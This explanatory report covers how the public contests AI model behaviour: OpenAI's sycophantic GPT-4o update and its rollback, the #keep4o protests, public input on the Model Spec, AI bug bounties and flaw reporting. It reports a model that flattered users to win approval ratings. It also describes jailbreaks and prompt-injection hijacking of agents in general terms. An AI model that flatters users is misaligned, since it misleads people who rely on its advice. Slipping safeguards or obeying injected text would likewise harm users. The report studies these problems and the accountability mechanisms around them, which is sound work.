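The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report an experiment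 that removed one change at a time, so how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings is unknown.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the launch:

- Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

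OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judged such tests by ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. If training on ratings had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, a test that measured approval would count the flattery as an improvement. The only evidence against the launch was the expert testers' unease, which was vague and came from a few people, so OpenAI gave more weight to the test results, which looked much more solid.

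OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI changed its deployment in less than a week, whereas Uber's drivers and Robodebt's victims took years to obtain such a change. OpenAI's change was also much easier to make, because the company still had the old version and owed nobody money.

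Public complaints were probably a major reason for the reversal. The timing fits, and OpenAI withdrew exactly what people had objected to. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the flattery "a big story" and had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up", but it also cited internal signals and early usage, and it didn't separate public posts from ratings. Ratings alone might not have been enough, since users in the trial had liked the same model.

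The rollback did nothing for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice, but it was not the only result. OpenAI also promised to change how it decides on launches:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
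- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected users to notice little difference.

OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. These promises are sensible responses to the faults it had found. Users can see whether OpenAI announces its updates, but they can't easily check the most important promise, because they never see the launches it blocks.

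### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any model since the one ChatGPT launched with.

Within hours, users were posting petitions and personal stories, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the complaints within days and restored GPT-4o as a legacy option. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that paying users got it back as their default, but this seems to be a mistake, because OpenAI later described GPT-4o as a model users had to choose.

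After GPT-4o was restored, users who selected it could still get replies from a different model. In September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected. Many protesters valued GPT-4o for those conversations.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it was doing so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and newer models now offered what GPT-4o's users had asked for. It said that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and more support for creative work, and let users adjust settings such as warmth and enthusiasm.

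Wu counted daily posts under the hashtag and found that the second protest, around the February retirement, reached a higher peak than the first in August. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite the protest. Developers could still pay for direct access to the November 2024 version, but on 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the later version that matched the one in ChatGPT.

The protesters therefore kept GPT-4o for about six more months. OpenAI had presented its return as extra time for people to move to other models, and then retired it, as it had planned to in August. The changes to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may be the more lasting result, since they affect every user of those models. But OpenAI credited the protesters with those changes in the same announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o, when it had an obvious reason to show that it had listened.

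### What the protesters said

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. They came from 381 accounts, an average of almost four posts each. Two researchers read every post and coded it for ten kinds of complaint.

About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user wrote that a chatbot persona called Rui could not exist on another model: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described practical dependence. One creative professional, for example, had built a business process around GPT-4o and lost it without notice. About 6% expressed both, and 59% fitted none of the ten codes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests interpreting the protest as a grief reaction rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Lai's figures support this only in part, because a substantial minority of the posts with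 a clear complaint were about work.

Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into a campaign about users' rights, using software to search each post for phrases about losing a choice and for phrases about rights, consent or a say in decisions. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. The two groups of posts showed no clear difference in expressions of grief or betrayal.

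The link was strongest in posts with coercive words such as "forced". About half of these used rights language, but there were only 31 of them. The 41 posts that described the loss of choice more mildly used rights language no more often than posts that barely mentioned the loss. Part of the link may come from how Lai defined the categories. Someone who complains of losing a choice will naturally add that users should have one, which the study counts as rights language. Lai reports an association and doesn't claim that the loss of choice caused the protest.

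Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
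| --- | --- |
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Only 2% of the classifiable posts were mainly about moving to another model or service. Lai also found few such posts in August, and offers an explanation based on Hirschman's exit and voice. If users believe that a companion exists only in GPT-4o, no competitor can supply it, so they can only pressure OpenAI. This is plausible, but both studies would miss people who had quietly left for another chatbot, because they had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag that asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o.

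### Whose complaints counted

OpenAI said it brought GPT-4o back after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", who subscribe to its two main paid plans for individuals. It did not restore the model for free users.

OpenAI loses revenue immediately when a subscriber cancels, but not when a free user leaves. The protesters knew this, and one post in Lai's collection reads, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." OpenAI may have limited the offer to subscribers to prevent cancellations, though it didn't say how many people had cancelled or threatened to. It may also have done so because running an extra model is expensive. Under either explanation, people who paid had more influence over which models stayed available. Posts on X don't reliably reveal who had a subscription, so neither Lai's study nor Wu's can show whether free users complained less.

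The same caution applies to the 0.1% figure, which OpenAI gave as a share of all users rather than of those who could choose GPT-4o. If, say, 5% of users had a plan that included the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Applied to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people, although fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day and the service has grown since. Even so, the people still using GPT-4o far outnumbered the 6,270 accounts that posted about it.

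OpenAI's decisions also lowered the figure. GPT-4o was no longer the default, so people had to find it in a menu, and the system could switch them to another model during the conversations they cared about most. Low use was a reasonable basis for retiring an old model, but weak evidence that users had come to prefer the replacement.

GPT-4o's low usage probably helps explain why the February protest failed. In August, OpenAI had just changed the service for everyone at once and couldn't be sure how many subscribers would leave. By January, it knew how few people chose GPT-4o, and so roughly how much it could lose.

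### Defending a model that people had called a flatterer

Users criticized GPT-4o in April for telling people what they wanted to hear. In August, users, possibly including some of the same people, begged OpenAI to keep it because it was warm and supportive.

The two groups were talking about slightly different versions of the model. The rollback had removed the April update, and OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But OpenAI still had doubts about GPT-4o. When discussing ChatGPT's safety, it listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the ways GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

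Some critics see the protest itself as evidence of a problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, a developer that gives in to such protests will tend to keep the models users are most attached to, whether or not those models are good for them. The business plan example raises the same problem, because a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user got real help or flattery.

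But if this argument applied to every complaint, OpenAI could too easily dismiss any objection to a model's removal as a symptom of attachment, and it would discount the opinions of the users who valued the model most. The argument also doesn't fit the protesters who missed using GPT-4o for work. And people can be attached to something that does them good. One user in Lai's collection credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and although a post can't prove this, OpenAI would be wrong to assume it's false.

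Counting ratings or posts can't show whether GPT-4o's warmth helped or harmed people. A better test would be to follow users for months and compare measures of well-being, such as their health and their relationships with other people. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would only partly solve this problem, since someone who depends too much on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

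The two protests conflict less if one looks at how OpenAI made the changes. In April it made an unannounced change to the personality of a model that hundreds of millions of people used, and in August it removed a model that some of them relied on, without giving them a choice. Users who disagreed about flattery could still agree that OpenAI should have warned them and let them keep the old version.

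### Asking the public about the rules

When OpenAI released the April update, it already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In its first account of the flattery, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. It had begun this work before the April complaints, and in February 2025 it described pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

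OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best response. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. Researchers then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

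The 80% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random rankings would agree about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the reasoning model was trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched the participants' partly because of that training and not because the Spec reflects their views. A fairer test would have people who know the Spec well rank at least a sample of the answers.

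OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and wrote proposals. The researcher caught things that the model missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent in one case, but this method would be hard to use with many more participants.

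Some of the proposals only clarified the wording of a principle that participants already shared, and others would have changed the principle itself. OpenAI staff then adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI also said that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

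A reasonable argument for that limit is that participants who judge one answer at a time might want ChatGPT to write a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a campaign used it to send millions of them. OpenAI says that its existing policies take such risks into account and that the study did not ask participants to, though it could have. The participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood them or respond to its reasons for refusing.

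Recruiting a varied group avoids one weakness of ratings and protests, which is that the people who speak up select themselves. But the group is not a random sample of users, because everyone had to read English, and it amounts to about one person for every 500,000 who used ChatGPT each week that spring. Users also can't join the study to object to a rule they dislike.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried a more direct method than OpenAI, whose participants saw only answers and not the rules behind them. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and propose their own. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result.

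### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because its models are becoming more capable and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That explanation gives little support for crediting the change to the protests of 2025 or the public study.

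Some of the new text does deal with the problems those protests exposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. It also warns against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should instead point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

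The Spec also drops most of its detailed style rules so that the model can adapt to each person's preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users can ask the model to take a side, but it should not take one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

This is a fairly good compromise between the two protests. Someone who misses GPT-4o can have a warm chatbot, but warmth alone should not make it agree that a bad plan is good. Keeping warmth separate from agreement will be hard, because a model that learns a person's preferences from past conversations may also learn that they dislike criticism. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and the April update broke a rule against sycophancy that was already in it.

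Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He regrets that OpenAI treated earlier instructions to love humanity and be curious as matters of style and retired them. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck among those values. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do when the values conflict. If he is right, OpenAI's question will be difficult to answer from the document alone. Few people would object to any of the five values in general, and readers can only disagree with the balance after seeing how OpenAI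 would decide a hard case.

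## Bug bounties and flaw reports for model behaviour

Flaw reports take much more time and skill than a thumbs-down, so some companies pay for them. Software companies have long used bug bounties to reward outsiders who report security holes. Several AI companies now also pay for reports about how their models behave, but their rules exclude much of the behaviour that users complain about.

### How a software bounty works

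An ordinary bounty has six stages:

1. Scope: the company lists the products that people may test, the flaws it will pay for and the methods it forbids.
2. Report: the finder describes a flaw and how to reproduce it.
3. Triage: staff reproduce the flaw, check whether someone else has already reported it, and rate how serious it is.
4. Fix: engineers change the software.
5. Payment: the company pays the finder, usually more for a more serious flaw.
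6. Disclosure: the finder may publish the details, normally after the fix.

Some companies run the same process without paying for reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% had an unpaid programme, 8% offered only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% had no public channel.

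A bounty works well when the company can reproduce a flaw, agree that it is one and remove it. All three are harder when the flaw is in a model's behaviour.

Language models often answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations about a certain medicine, and a user reports one of them. An employee who tries the reported prompt ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report, even though the chatbot would give the dangerous advice about 5,000 times in 100,000 such conversations.

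People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. A program that lets a stranger read your email is plainly broken, but a chatbot that gives a wrong or tasteless answer may be working as well as its developer expects. The travel company Skyscanner excludes some issues from its bounty as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Including implicit policies makes the definition usefully broad, but the finder and the developer can easily disagree about what those policies are.

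Models are also harder to fix than conventional software. An engineer can often repair a program by changing a few lines of code, but changing a model's behaviour may mean retraining it, which can introduce new faults. OpenAI has said it keeps model behaviour issues out of its security bounty partly because they "cannot be fixed directly".

Finally, one flaw may affect many companies' products. A shop's chatbot may run on another company's model, and a customer who finds a fault may not know whose model it is. Models from different developers can also share a weakness. Piao and colleagues describe how researchers told several companies that the same way of encoding text could fool their language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

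### Twitter's cropping algorithm

In 2021, Twitter ran the first well-known bounty for biased behaviour. It covered an algorithm that the company had used since 2018 to crop pictures in timelines. The algorithm had learned from eye-tracking data to predict where people tend to look first. It scored every part of a picture and centred the crop on the highest-scoring part.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. The thread grew into a controversy over a weekend as users posted their own tests with people of different races, genders and ages (Tech Brew, 2021). In some tests, the algorithm cropped out Barack Obama in favour of a white face.

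Twitter replied on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). It said that before launch it had put two faces from different demographic groups in one picture and recorded which face the algorithm favoured. It had repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups and had found no racial or gender bias. Twitter admitted that it should have published this test, promised a more rigorous one, and said it would rely less on automatic cropping and let people see how a picture would look before they posted it.

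The company published the new results in May 2021, in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). An unbiased algorithm would choose each face half the time. Twitter reported these differences from that standard:

| Comparison | Difference | In favour of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 8% | Women |
| White and Black people | 4% | White people |
| White and Black women | 7% | White women |
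| White and Black men | 2% | White men |

If these figures are percentage points, the algorithm chose the white face about 54 times in 100. Twitter found no evidence for users' other complaint, that it focused on women's bodies. Only about three crops in 100 were centred away from the head, for men and women alike, and those were centred on things like the number on a sports shirt.

The second study doesn't really contradict the first. In 200 trials, chance can easily move the result by seven points in either direction, so the original test could have missed a four-point racial bias. The users were right that the algorithm favoured white faces, but the examples they shared made the bias look much stronger than it was on average.

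Twitter had begun to remove the algorithm before it published these results. In March 2021 it started testing a version of its phone app that showed pictures of standard proportions in full, and in May it released this version to everyone. Twitter concluded that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people".

The bounty came more than two months later. Twitter (2021) published the code and invited anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to look for further harms between 30 July and 6 August. It awarded five prizes worth $7,000 in total, according to Tech Brew. Some of the winning entries found the following:

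- Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won first prize by showing that the algorithm gave a face a higher score after a beauty filter had made it slimmer, younger, or lighter or warmer in skin tone.
- A team called Halt AI showed that the algorithm cropped out elderly and disabled people (Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*).
- Roya Pakzad used memes in two languages to show that it preferred Latin script to Arabic.
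- Another entrant found that it favoured emoji with light skin, according to 9to5Mac.

The bounty therefore can't have caused the removal of automatic cropping. Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) gives the same order of events, and a spokesperson said the company had mostly eliminated the algorithm by then, according to Hi-Network. The users who complained deserve most of the credit. Twitter promised to cut back on automatic cropping within weeks of Madland's tweet, before it had itself found any bias, and it later thanked users for their criticism.

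The bounty still found problems that Twitter's staff had not looked for. The staff had tested for bias by race and gender, and in a week outsiders found problems with age, disability and language. If Twitter had held the contest in 2018, it might have learned this before the algorithm cropped anyone's pictures. But Twitter described the contest as a one-off and told people not to send such reports to its permanent security bounty.

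Kulynych saw a limit to this approach. He pointed out that harm often comes from how a company designed its product, not from a mistake it wants to correct (The Next Web, *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic*, 2021). Twitter's case supports him, since the company solved the problem by dropping the automatic crop, without having to make the algorithm fair.

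### What AI companies pay for

In August 2024 Anthropic said it already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. It also began offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safety system it had not yet released. A jailbreak gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal one works consistently across many topics. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore exaggerates slightly when it reports that no technology company at the time had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

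OpenAI and Anthropic have since started several programmes with different rules:

| Programme | What it covers | Who may take part | Top reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's classifier bounty (2025) | Universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Invited researchers | $25,000 |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | The public | $7,500 |
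| OpenAI's Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks concerning biological risks | Researchers whose application OpenAI accepts | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 (2026) | Jailbreaks concerning cyberattacks | Anyone | None |

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is the closest programme to a general channel for objections. It was opened for problems that don't count as security holes (OpenAI, 2026). Most of it concerns agents, which are models that can act for a user, for example by browsing the web or sending messages. OpenAI will pay for a report that text from an attacker can hijack a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. Less reliable attacks don't qualify, although a criminal could try one on thousands of people.

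The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks and answers that merely break OpenAI's content rules, such as rude language. OpenAI may reward other reports if they show a direct path to harm and a specific fix. A report on the sycophantic April 2025 update would probably not have qualified, because the update was hard to tie to one harmful event.

The rewards also suggest that OpenAI values security reports more than safety reports. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news summary, puts the top safety reward at $7,500. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top reward for an exceptional security finding to $172,000, about 23 times as much (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

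The terms on secrecy vary too. Bio Bounty participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to OpenAI's announcement. Participants in Anthropic's unpaid programme for Fable 5 sign no such agreement, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. AI Frontiers would like Anthropic to extend these terms to other kinds of jailbreak, including those that concern biological and chemical weapons.

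Google has a bounty for its AI products and a separate one for abuse. Its rules list four categories of prompt attack, and the AI bounty accepts three of them. Google directs reports of offensive or illegal content elsewhere. It excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing them completely may be infeasible.

Piao and colleagues counted how often companies' policies accepted or excluded particular flaws. The table gives some of their results:

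| Flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hijacking a model through text it reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (inventing facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, because only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws at all. Still, companies are clearly more likely to accept a flaw that resembles an ordinary security hole, in which one person attacks another person or the company. Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks makes sense for security but less sense for safety in general, because a chatbot can also mislead someone about a medicine within that person's own session.

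Companies rarely publish the results of these programmes. The best figures come from a public contest in February 2025, in which Anthropic asked people to defeat a new safety system on a demonstration version of Claude. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000.

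Anthropic tested an updated version of the system in its next bounty, later that year. The contest may well have influenced the update, but the figures don't show which changes came from the winning entries. OpenAI's announcements of its safety and biology bounties don't include the number of reports, payments or fixes, so readers have no equivalent of the Medicare statistics to judge them by.

### A standard form for reporting flaws

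*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, proposed a more general system. Shayne Longpre, one of the lead authors, complained in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that people either email a flaw to the developer and never hear back, or shame the company on social media. Longpre said neither gets problems fixed reliably, although public shaming did work on Twitter.

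The first part of the proposal is a standard report form. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its main fields. Someone could have filled it in for Twitter's cropping algorithm like this, with invented test results:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| System | Automatic picture cropping in Twitter's phone app, with the version number |
| Time | 19 September 2020, 14:00 |
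| Description | When a picture contains a white and a Black person, the crop tends to show the white person |
| How to reproduce it | Join two portraits into one picture, post it, swap their positions and repeat with other pairs |
| Frequency | The crop showed the white person in 540 of 1,000 pictures |
| Policy violated | Any commitment by Twitter to treat users equally |
| Tags for setting priorities | Racial bias; affects anyone who posts pictures of people |

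The frequency field is there because models behave inconsistently. A developer who knows that a fault appears 5% of the time won't dismiss the report after ten failed attempts to reproduce it. In the cropping example, the count of 540 out of 1,000 also makes chance an unlikely explanation, which a few striking pictures couldn't do.

No one can use the policy field to decide what counts as a flaw if the developer has made no relevant commitment. Longpre and colleagues describe a 2024 trial at the DEF CON hacker conference that handled this better. The organisers gave participants a document stating a model's purpose, asked for statistical evidence with each report, and had an independent panel settle disputes. A developer could adopt all of this, but it would have to accept that the panel might overrule it.

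The second part of the proposal is for developers to run reporting programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which researchers may need in order to measure a flaw. Testers would lose the proposed safe harbour only if there was evidence that they had broken the developer's published testing rules. The proposal also includes a way to report flaws anonymously and still discuss them with the developer.

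The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it. For a flaw in a widely used model, that could include the developer, companies that host the model, makers of apps built on it, developers of similar models and government agencies. The center would tell the public about the flaw after a delay, which it could extend if a fix took longer.

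### What developers have adopted

No major developer appears to have adopted the whole proposal, but parts of it are in use. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts some flaws beyond security, as the proposal recommended, but its scope is far narrower than the proposal's. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 comes closest to the proposal on disclosure because it lets researchers warn other companies, but it covers only one type of flaw in one model. Neither company has clearly credited the proposal.

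Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. But a safe harbour that covers only flaws within the programme's scope may not protect someone who tests for bias or bad medical advice.

Some of the same authors have built a working version of the form, called FLARE-AI. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which of up to 30 further fields they see. Only six are compulsory, and the steps for reproducing the flaw and statistics on how often it occurs are optional. Reporters can then download the report or send it to several developers, security bodies and public databases at once.

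OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and Longpre and colleagues report that several organisations have committed to receive reports through the system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, described the site as a demo. The system's effect on how many people report flaws, or how quickly developers fix them, is still unknown. Developers are also no more obliged to act on a FLARE-AI report than on an email.

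### Bad reports and dangerous ones

Making reports easier to send could overwhelm the people who read them. Software bounties already have this problem, because AI tools can produce plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private programme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google froze its bounty for open-source software. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that poorly researched submissions were making the real flaws harder to find.

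Reports about model behaviour could be worse, since anyone can get a strange answer from a chatbot and call it a flaw. A standard form helps by prompting reporters for evidence that staff can check quickly. But the security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI warned that a long form would discourage people from reporting. They also expected many near-identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software to group them. This seems better than closing the channel to strangers, because a hundred reports of the same fault are also evidence of how common it is. Private programmes are easier to manage, but they would not have invited Madland, an ordinary user with no record of finding flaws.

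Publishing a flaw can also help people who want to exploit it, especially if the developer needs months to retrain a model and other companies' models have the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no central store of reports and lets reporters decide who receives them. It refuses reports of child sexual abuse material, where even sending the evidence may be a crime, and directs people to the proper authorities.

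Secrecy also has drawbacks. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak under a strict non-disclosure agreement may be unable to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with their competitors. For dangerous flaws, the best compromise seems to be to delay publication but let researchers warn other developers privately. Anthropic already allows this for cyberattacks, so it is at least feasible.

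### Who decides what is in scope

A developer that writes the rules of its own bounty can exclude the flaws it least wants to hear about. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are too narrow. Piao and colleagues offer some evidence that companies' priorities differ from the public's. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents in their sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about these problems.

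The companies can reasonably reply that a bounty should pay for faults they can fix. If OpenAI paid for every false statement by ChatGPT, it would spend a lot and learn little, because it already knows that its models sometimes invent facts. Piao and colleagues don't ask for payment, but they recommend that companies at least track safety problems through dedicated channels and share the data with outside researchers.

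That reply doesn't cover faults that are both serious and hard to fix. Such a fault may be a reason to restrict or withdraw a model, but OpenAI's rules favour reports that come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A bounty of this kind can lead to system changes, but it gives nobody a reason to report that a product should not be on sale. Google says that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". Twitter responded to one such risk by removing the feature.

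An outside organisation can also set a bounty's scope. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that accepts reports of flaws in any company's AI system and passes them on to the companies affected. Developers therefore have less control over which flaws people report, though they still decide whether to fix them.

### Public incident databases

Someone whose complaint falls outside every bounty can send it to a public database. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where an AI system was involved in harm. Journalists, researchers and members of the public submit cases about any company's system, and editors review each one. The database held 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. Others include the AIAAIC Repository, run by independent researchers, and the AI Vulnerability Database, which also accepts flaws that have not yet hurt anyone.

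These databases avoid several problems with bounties. The developer doesn't choose the scope, the reporter doesn't sign a secrecy agreement, and anyone can look for patterns across companies, as Piao and colleagues did. But a developer doesn't have to read an entry, reply to it or correct anything, so filing one is barely a way to object. Developers that do read the entries may find them hard to use, because a news story about a chatbot's bad advice seldom includes the model version or the exact prompt.

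The databases are also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on media reports, so it probably includes too many cases of political misinformation and too few technical failures that a company quietly fixed. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of the company mentions in Piao and colleagues' sample, which may reflect how widely ChatGPT is used and reported on.

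Some newer schemes would require companies to report incidents themselves, as the EU's AI Act does for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. In August 2026 an industry alliance that includes the Linux Foundation proposed SAFE, a confidential exchange for security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. The alliance would look for failures that recur across its members and recommend changes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in early August that more than 120 organisations had joined, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

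## Whistleblowing at AI companies: the law and the record

People who report flaws through a bounty or a public database mostly see what a company has already released. Employees also see unreleased models, internal test results and the arguments over whether to launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it anyway in April 2025. An employee whose warning doesn't change the company's decision can drop the matter or take it outside the company, but going outside may mean losing their job or breaching a confidentiality agreement.

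Whistleblower laws are supposed to reduce that risk, but they fit AI poorly because most protect only reports of illegal conduct. A developer that releases a dangerous model after weak testing may not be breaking any law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the US has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

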